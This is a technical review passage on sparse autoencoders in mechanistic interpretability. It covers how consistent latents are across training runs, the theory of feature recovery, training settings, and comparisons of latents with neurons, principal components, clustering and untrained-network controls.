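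Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and the two shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, shared 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted its activity with 87 per cent accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A good description therefore does not show that a latent would reappear in another run.

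The overlap fell as the width or *K* increased and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, it was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. In Pythia, the overlap was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers.

Autoencoders trained from the same seed can falsely appear to agree. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. The shared seed may partly explain the success of studies that match latents between layers in that release.

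Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the codes can differ between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable. For example, two runs might both have a latent for French text but activate it on different sentences.

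### Which latents come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *K* = 64, and counted how often each latent of one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On average, stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones. The descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases or broader meanings. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable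 latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

Unstable latents may still reflect real structure, since two runs may describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. Principal component analysis has the same ambiguity when two features are equally strong. The unstable latents of different GPT-2 runs occupied similar regions of the space, but those regions had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and regions that large overlap considerably by chance.

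One remedy is to collect the latents from several runs, remove near-duplicates and initialise a new autoencoder with those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the autoencoder that Gerasimov and colleagues built this way explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

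The archetypal autoencoder described earlier is stable because its atoms are constrained. This stability helps when comparing results across runs, but it is weaker evidence that the atoms are real features, because the constraint itself leaves them less freedom to differ. In the extreme case, a fixed, untrained dictionary would be identical in every run.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders can disagree even if there is a fixed set of true features. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most *K* atomic features from a long list, with positive weights that the vector determines. They prove that if the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of features, any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly must use at least twice as many atoms on some inputs.

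Real dictionaries are too small to hold the whole list. The recovery principle concerns what they learn instead. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all features except the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* atoms and a loss close to the best possible recovers every feature with

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and rarer features pass the test. The proof requires the right *K*, and it requires that any two features sometimes occur without each other.

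Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would be convenient, but it could not describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" cover more situations, so they are worth including even in a small vocabulary.

The guarantee is weak. If the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², then *T*(*m*) is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the number of guaranteed features grows only as √*m*. With *C* = 1, the theorem guarantees only 64 true features in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 362 in one of 131,072. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

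The principle leads to three predictions. Peng and colleagues tested them using TopK autoencoders on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with widths from 512 to 131,072 and 90 million training texts.

1. **Larger dictionaries keep many latents of smaller ones.** In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions on the Gemini model and 69 per cent on the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead of directions, the shares were 60 and 66 per cent. Common latents were more likely to persist.
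2. **Dictionaries trained on different text share latents.** The 26 to 59 per cent reported above come from this test.
3. **Large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific features.** On labelled prefixes, places and species, the best latents for every level of the hierarchy scored highest, on average, at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

The third prediction contradicts the usual picture of feature splitting, in which general latents disappear for good as the dictionary grows. On the Gemini model, Peng and colleagues found a latent for texts starting with "a" that disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which the best "a" latent was active:

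| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At the middle width, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions still contained part of the direction for "a", so the general feature had merged into them, as in the earlier dog example of absorption. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. Similarly, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, each of which had its own latent in the largest dictionary. This analysis treats the largest dictionary's latents as the true features, but the theory has yet to establish that they are.

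The "a" latent may have returned because of a higher *K* rather than a greater width. Peng and colleagues used *K* = 32 up to a width of 4,096, then 64, and 128 for the two largest dictionaries. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the higher *K* as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too low a *K* may be the main cause of splitting. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a higher L0 reduces absorption. Both results make it doubtful that a wider dictionary would help if L0 stays the same.

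### Do the two findings conflict?

The figures of 30 per cent and 70 per cent measure different things. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal width trained with different seeds, while Peng and colleagues tested whether the latents of a small dictionary reappear in larger ones. Most latents in a dictionary of 4,096 are common features, while most in a dictionary of 131,072 are rare. Larger dictionaries also offer more candidates for a match. Peng and colleagues' figures for directions use the decoder alone, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required agreement in the encoder. An embedding of a whole text may also behave differently from an MLP's output on a single token.

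The results are consistent with each other if common features are stable and rare ones are not, as Gerasimov and colleagues also found on GPT-2. The decline in overlap with width is compatible with the recovery principle too. In the example above, the number of guaranteed features grows as √*m*, so their share of the dictionary falls as 1/√*m*. The number of shared latents can rise while the percentage drops. At 30 per cent overlap, a dictionary of 131,072 latents still shares about 39,000.

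The disagreement is about the rest of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose see an autoencoder as one useful way to divide up the space and expect larger ones to diverge further. Peng and colleagues expect larger ones, with a suitable *K*, to recover more of a single true list of features. Training autoencoders on the same activations, with several seeds at each width, could help decide between these views. If the number of latents shared by all seeds stopped growing while the dictionary kept growing, that would count against Peng and colleagues' theory.

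The evidence so far supports trusting common latents that reappear across runs, but not treating the whole dictionary as an inventory of the model's features. A 70 per cent match also doesn't precisely confirm the theory, because the theory's guarantee is weak enough to be consistent with a much lower figure.

### Six settings on an image classifier

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, varied six settings on the image classifier ResNet-50. Their autoencoders did not rebuild activations. They rebuilt contributions, which estimate how much each channel adds to the score of the class that the network chooses. The team used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and four layers, and compared each variant with a standard version:

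| Setting | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0 to 0.01 | minimal |
| Activation threshold | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | moderate, mainly in middle layers |
| Width | 1, 3 or 5 times the number of channels | less stable in later layers at 1 |
| Random seed | several | almost none |
| Hidden units in the encoder | 128 to 4,096 | worse reconstruction when too few |
| Atoms without negative entries | yes or no | moderate |

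The small effect of the seed does not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose, because Melander and colleagues made a much coarser comparison. For each class, they added up all the latents whose activity correlated above 0.2 with the class, then compared the sums. These sums could be nearly identical even if no single latent matched, for example if one run had separate latents for a panda's face and body while another had separate latents for pandas in trees and pandas on the ground. The experiment therefore shows that information about a class is stable as a whole, but does not show that individual latents are stable.

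The penalty's weak effect is also specific to this design, where a threshold already keeps the codes sparse. The finding about width is more likely to apply to other designs. A dictionary no larger than the number of channels was too small, and widening it from three to five times that number mostly added redundant latents.

### Starting values

The starting values below suit a first autoencoder on a language model of a few billion parameters. The ratings refer to the evidence for each setting's effect, not for the exact starting value.

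| Setting | Effect | Evidence | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | more latents rebuild more, but can split or absorb general ones | strong for reconstruction, moderate for splitting | 16,000, then 65,000 for comparison |
| L0 | higher values rebuild more and reduce absorption; lower ones are often easier to describe | strong for reconstruction, moderate otherwise | 50 to 150 |
| Encoder type | newer types rebuild better than ReLU with L1; nesting reduces absorption | strong for these two effects, weak for small variations | BatchTopK or JumpReLU, nested if general latents matter |
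| Layer | some early layers are harder to rebuild without damage | moderate, few models | a middle layer |
| Site | attention outputs are hardest to replace | moderate, few models | residual stream |
| Training text | dictionaries from different text share about a quarter to three fifths of their latents | moderate, embedding models only | text similar to the inputs under study |
| Context length | short passages exclude long-range features | weak, mostly reasoning | as long as the passages under study |
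| Averaging over turns | fewer and broader latents, less detail | weak, one model and an AI judge | single tokens; averages for surveying long chats |
| Initialisation | starting near data lowers L0 and error | moderate, one team | 80 per cent data, 20 per cent random |
| Learning rate | the highest workable rate falls as 1/√width | moderate, two model families | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, checked by a short sweep |
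| Training tokens | scores level off early, agreement between seeds improves for longer | moderate | 500 million for 16,000 latents, more for wider dictionaries |
| Random seed | changes many of the rarer latents | strong | at least three runs, keeping track of which latents recur |

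## Comparisons with neurons, principal components and clustering

A sparse autoencoder takes far more computation to train than principal component analysis or k-means, and neurons need no training beyond the network's own. The extra computation is justified only if latents are better units than these alternatives. The methods are hard to compare fairly because they differ in how many units they have, how many they use at once and how researchers choose which ones to score.

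### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a researcher looks for the unit that best separates 50 legal texts from 50 others. Each unit's score is its AUROC, the probability that it is more active on a random legal text than on a random other text. Units unrelated to law average 0.5, but with so few texts their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 768 such units will score about 0.68, and the best of 65,536 about 0.75. A wide dictionary can therefore outscore a small layer's neurons even if none of the dictionary's units is related to law. Choosing the unit on one set of texts and scoring it on another removes this advantage.

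Dictionaries of equal size can use very different amounts of information to describe an activation vector. K-means with 16,384 prototypes represents the vector by the index of one prototype, which takes 14 bits. A TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and *K* = 32 needs about 330 bits to identify the active latents, plus the bits for their 32 strengths. Principal components are limited in a different way, because the top 32 are the same for every vector, whereas the autoencoder selects a new set of latents each time.

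The methods should also learn from the same vectors, taken from the same site in the network. This matters most for neurons, because several studies have used residual stream coordinates as their "neurons", although there is no particular reason to expect training to align meanings with those coordinates.

Finally, most latents sampled at random from a wide dictionary are active much less often than a typical neuron. A unit active on one token in ten thousand is usually easier to describe than one active on a tenth of all tokens. A difference in description scores can therefore reflect how often the units are active as much as how well they match the network's features.

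### Early comparisons

Before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models, researchers already doubted that individual neurons were good units for interpretation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models in which Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues made a broader comparison on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used the automated interpretability score to compare latents with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions whose activities are as statistically independent as possible). The latents scored highest on average, though their lead shrank in later layers. The team also copied parts of the activations from one sentence into another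 to change which of two names the model would give. Copying a few latents worked better than copying the same number of principal components, or the same number of latents from an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty. The comparison with that autoencoder isolates the effect of sparsity.

The description scores are less decisive. A principal component is non-zero on nearly every token, and its positive and negative ends may have different meanings, so a test based on when a unit is active puts it at a disadvantage. The residual stream's coordinates were also unlikely to be meaningful units.

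Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in the 512-neuron MLP layer of their one-layer model. A human annotator rated the interpretability of both on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. For latents, the annotator rated examples from separate ranges of activation, and the median range scored 12. This large gap did much to turn the field away from neurons. But the analysis centred on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons, so each latent could represent something narrower than a neuron did. The team had also trained an autoencoder with 512 latents, which would have allowed a more even comparison. The results from a one-layer model also may not hold for large models.

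### How much variance k-means explains

Sparse autoencoders often explain over 90 per cent of the variance in activations, which might suggest that activations are sums of a few features. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, tested in a weekend experiment whether k-means could do as well. If it could, the autoencoders' success might be due only to activations forming groups. He used two layers of Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 numbers, and gave k-means as many prototypes as the autoencoders had latents, about 4,000 or 16,000.

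Heimersheim first reported that k-means explained up to 90 per cent of the variance, which only autoencoders with an L0 above 100 could match. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen then pointed out errors. The larger one was that Heimersheim had calculated explained variance differently from the database that supplied the autoencoder scores. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, but this made little difference. After the corrections, k-means explained 72 to 87 per cent, comparable to basic autoencoders but below the better ones.

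Engels also tried to reproduce the result. On Pythia he initially got only 60 per cent. On GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 prototypes explained about 87 per cent, while an autoencoder with 32 active latents explained about 95 per cent and one with only four did about as well as k-means. Others in the discussion asked whether k-means had made several passes through the data while the autoencoders made only one. They also suspected that clustering would do worse on larger models, where a token belongs to several groups at once.

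Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. When he plotted explained variance against the number of active atoms on a logarithmic scale, k-means and the autoencoders lay roughly on one line. He also combined clustering with principal components to allow more than one active atom, and this method did about as well as basic autoencoders. The clusters he looked at each seemed to have a single meaning, but he checked only a few, informally.

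As a further control, Heimersheim applied k-means to random data and got a tentative figure of 70 to 85 per cent of the variance explained, which he had not checked. The figure cannot be right for data that vary equally in all 512 directions, because information theory limits any 14-bit code to explaining less than 4 per cent of the variance of such data. If it is correct, his random data must have varied mostly along a few directions, as activations do. A few dominant directions would then be enough to produce high explained variance, even without natural groups or sparse features. One would have to compare how well the network performs on the two kinds of reconstruction, which he considered the more important test.

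### Clustering differences instead of activations

A prototype represents a combination of features. The difference between two activation vectors contains only what the inputs do not share, so clustering differences might isolate single features. *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2026) proposes this clustering as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. The title refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who treated concepts as differences.

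The four points used throughout, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), give twelve differences between ordered pairs of distinct points. Four are (4, 0) or its opposite, four are (0, 2) or its opposite, and the other four mix the two features. Clustering the differences can therefore recover both features as directions, whereas k-means with two prototypes on the points themselves found only the stronger one.

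Cornet and colleagues justify the method through discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find the direction that best separates two classes. It compares the difference between the class means with the spread inside each class. Clustering many differences is a way to look for such directions without labels. To make the extracted concepts more diverse, they also weight the clustering by skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. A yes/no feature present in half the inputs has a skewness of 0, and one present in 1 per cent has almost 10, so skewness can help to pick out rare features.

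The method was tested on five models covering images, language and audio, and its concepts were measured for quality, diversity and consistency. It surpassed earlier sparse autoencoders in concept quality and came close to methods trained with labels. Changing activations along the extracted directions also steered the models' behaviour, so the directions do not merely correlate with labels.

A rough calculation suggests that the method could struggle when a layer represents many features. With ten independent features, each present in 1 per cent of inputs, two random inputs that differ at all differ in exactly one feature about 91 per cent of the time. With a thousand such features, two random inputs differ in about 20 on average, and practically no pair differs in just one. Clustering random differences would then involve too many combinations of features, as clustering the activations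 does. Choosing pairs of similar inputs would help, as would a weighting that emphasises one feature at a time. Good results on labelled concepts therefore do not show that the method could replace a wide dictionary as a list of everything a layer represents.

### Separating labelled concepts

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder latents with the coordinates of the activation vectors the autoencoders were trained on. They used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with five datasets labelled for properties such as news topic and part of speech.

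They first took the 80 most active units for each concept and counted how many were common to all concepts. For four parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the coordinates were shared, compared with about 18 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 16,000. But a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths, which this count ignores. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared each unit's full distributions of activity. With *k* concepts, the separability of a unit is

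√((H(average distribution) − average of the H for each concept) / log₂ *k*)

where H is the entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the unit's activity has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For example, a unit with only two levels that is high on 80 per cent of sports articles and 20 per cent of business articles scores 0.53. The score for a layer is the average over all its units:

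| Gemma 2 units | Parts of speech | News topics | DBpedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 285 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The latents did better everywhere, and wider and sparser dictionaries did best. However, the score favours sparse units by definition, because a unit that is active for only one concept gets 1, even if it is active on only one token in the whole dataset. If 39 per cent of the latents in the widest dictionary scored 1 for this reason, and the others separated parts of speech no better than the coordinates do, the average would be 0.60. Scoring an untrained dictionary with equally sparse units would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity alone.

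The interventions are better evidence. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from the model's predictions while leaving the others intact. Their method weakens each unit's activation according to how typical that value is of the target concept. On news topics, applying it to coordinates lowered accuracy on the target topic by 35 percentage points more than on the others. For latents from the widest dictionary, at an L0 of 93, the difference was 60 points. Across the Gemma 2 tests, latents did better than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers switched the selected units off completely, latents did better in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depended on using the strength of the activations.

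On DeepSeek-R1, the precision came with higher perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Applying the method to coordinates raised perplexity by 0.18 on the news data, while applying it to latents raised it by 4.24. Latents raised perplexity more than coordinates did on all five datasets. On Gemma 2, the widest dictionary at an L0 of 93 raised perplexity less than coordinates did on four of the five.

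The coordinates in this study come from the residual stream after the last layer, just before the model computes its output. The study therefore compares autoencoders with an arbitrary set of axes and does not show how autoencoders compare with the neurons inside an MLP.

### Neurons as parts of circuits

Arora and colleagues made that comparison directly by tracing circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a set of units that together produce a behaviour. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select units and 40 other pairs to test them.

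They tested a circuit by setting every unit outside it to its average value. Let *m* be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with nothing intact) / (*m* of the whole model − *m* with nothing intact)

The faithfulness is 0.9 if the whole model has a preference of 4, the model with nothing intact has 0, and the circuit alone has 3.6. They also averaged out the circuit and left everything else intact. This should make the preference disappear if the circuit contains everything relevant.

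The comparison depended heavily on which activations were treated as neurons. An MLP first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector for the residual stream. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of this output vector as the neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of actual neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than circuits of latents from Llama Scope. When they switched to a more accurate way of estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and the gap between neurons and latents trained on MLP outputs closed. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

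The rules favoured the autoencoders in one respect. The part of an activation vector that an autoencoder fails to rebuild could join the circuit as a single unit, although it is a whole vector of unexplained content. Neurons leave no such remainder. But subject–verb agreement depends on one simple distinction, singular or plural, and the sentences follow templates, so small circuits on this task do not show that neuron circuits would be as small on open-ended text. Circuit size also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the neurons, although in a second task, Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons with readable roles, such as linking a city to its state.

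### The case that neurons were misread

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata challenged the original reason for abandoning neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and took part in the early research on polysemantic neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Part of the argument concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. This layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons, which researchers explained by superposition. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser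 neurons, such as one for all cars, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated things, so this result is a serious objection to superposition, at least for image classifiers.

Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He says that no later neurons recover the car feature from this combination, although researchers had assumed they would. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

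In current language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input after passing one of them through a gating function. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs, called poles, can have different roles. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and he says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing.

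He argues that most of the apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call these inputs unrelated.

An example by Bricken and colleagues helps explain when networks would mix unrelated inputs. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron detects only A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it detects both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

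In this example the choice of pair is arbitrary, but it matters if inputs share continuations. Suppose A and B are both followed by the same two tokens, each half the time, while C and D keep their own continuations. Grouping A with B then gives a loss of 0.69, and grouping A with C gives 1.04. The training objective thus favours neurons that group inputs with similar consequences, as Cammarata's account requires, but it can still produce arbitrary groups among inputs that have nothing in common.

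The 90 per cent estimate relies on a judgement of whether examples are related, which is its weak point because people and language models are good at finding a theme in any collection of examples. A useful control would mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons and present them to the same judge as if they came from one. If the judge often found "one main job" in these mixtures too, the estimate would mean little.

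### Sparse, describable and predictable

A more technical study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

To test sparsity, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, in every layer at once. The language model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives the correct next token would typically fall by about 6 per cent.

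They then asked how many roles a neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than comparing only the texts that activate it, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were polysemantic, with a few modes.

AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

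- **Detection:** a judge with the description told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers substituted the predictions for the real values. Where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing it, relative to the most that could be undone.
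- **Synthesis:** a model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these, because the predictions must be accurate enough for the network to use. Detection against random text is easier. If a neuron were strongly active in only one passage in a hundred, a judge that classified 95 per cent of both active and inactive passages correctly would still be wrong about most of the passages it flagged as active. The test would be harder if the inactive passages were on the same topic as the active ones.

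The results are strongest for extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues argue that the network also depends most on these activations. Neurons are thus easy to describe when their activations are extreme but not when they are weaker, which fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's earlier comparison of neurons with learned units.

Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline. This addresses Szegedy's earlier finding, because neurons would not be special if random directions were just as orderly. But a random direction mixes thousands of neurons, which makes it a weak baseline, and a neuron that beats it could still be worse than an autoencoder's latent.

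Later the same month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

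Judging neurons by their outputs changes the question slightly, because a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once. Latents would probably look cleaner by this standard too, so a comparison should apply the same standard to neurons and latents. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

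*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still assumed that neurons are polysemantic. It studied a one-layer model, so this assumption and Goodfire's findings could both be right if neurons become less polysemantic in larger networks.

### Objections to the neuron studies

One objection concerns what "sparse" means. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share of neurons fell with size. The number rose:

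| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. Autoencoders typically have 50 to 150 active latents per token (their L0). The neurons in use are a small fraction of the layer, but there are still far more of them to read than there are active latents in an autoencoder.

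Goodfire's own figure also looks less favourable once the model's shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and Goodfire left it intact when pruning. With it included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to stay within the same loss.

The router may also partly explain why the neurons look clean. Neurons in experts appear very selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups found by k-means, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the inputs first may make many kinds of unit look clean. It is unclear whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

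testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. Interpretability is supposed to help anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a neuron's description should also hold for unusual text. The post suggests testing prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A neuron with one job on ordinary web text could have another on any of these. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

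This objection applies at least as strongly to autoencoders. A new dataset can change a neuron's description, but training an autoencoder on a new dataset changes the latents themselves. Dictionaries trained on different text shared only about a quarter to three fifths of their latents. An autoencoder's latents also depend on the random seed used to train it, whereas two research groups that study the same model always study the same neurons.

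### What a direct test would need

Goodfire's study and the published evaluations of autoencoders measure different things, so their scores are not directly comparable. Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer at once, whereas loss recovered is usually measured with activations replaced at a single site. The damage from using autoencoders in every layer would accumulate. Autoencoders also have a reconstruction error that neurons lack, and Gao and colleagues' formula implies that extra width cannot remove all of it. Autoencoders might therefore be unable to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent at any ordinary L0.

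A direct test would be to train autoencoders on the MLP activations of the same model and plot the rise in loss against the number of active units, for both neurons and latents. With few active units, latents may raise the loss less than neurons, because one latent can stand for a pattern across many neurons. With more units, neurons should eventually raise it less, because keeping all of them leaves the model unchanged. The point where the curves cross would show which method suits a reader who can examine, say, a hundred units per layer.

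The same agents should then write the descriptions, and the same judge should test them on both random passages and text that nearly activates the unit. Sampling units in proportion to their effect on the loss would keep the many rare latents from dominating the average. The simulation test especially suits this comparison because it puts the predicted activations back into the network and measures the effect on loss for either kind of unit. Running the comparison on both ordinary web text and the unusual texts that testingthewaters lists would also show whether either kind of unit keeps its meaning outside the data used to describe it.

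## Controls with untrained networks and random dictionaries

Comparing latents with neurons or clusters does not show whether a high score depends on anything the network has learned. To test this, researchers remove the training from one part of the experiment, leave the rest unchanged and score the units as before. They can apply an autoencoder to an untrained network, or fix part of the autoencoder at random values. As with a placebo in a drug trial, only improvement over the control counts as an effect of training.

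If an untrained network or a random dictionary scores as well as its trained counterpart, the score may be weak, the dictionary may not match the network's features, or the network may have no such features. Equal scores directly support only the first explanation, because a score that doesn't distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one can't be used to show that the trained one is wrong.

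### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then did the same for three untrained versions of the models:

- the weights with which Pythia's training had begun
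- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors

They also ran the trained models on noise, replacing a token's embedding with fresh random numbers each time it occurred so that no token had a consistent vector.

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents. A judge then used each description to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the latent was active. Scores were similar for trained and untrained models across sizes and layers, but far lower for noise. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and untrained models. Loss recovered was not useful, because an untrained model predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction.

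In another test, the description score changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained a very small autoencoder, with four active latents, on the 1-billion-parameter model. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but its description scores were about the same.

Trained and untrained models did differ in the range of tokens on which a latent was active. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of the latent's activity over the vocabulary, which is 0 for a latent active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. The entropy rose with depth in trained models but tended to stay low in untrained ones. One latent in an untrained model responded to "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark.

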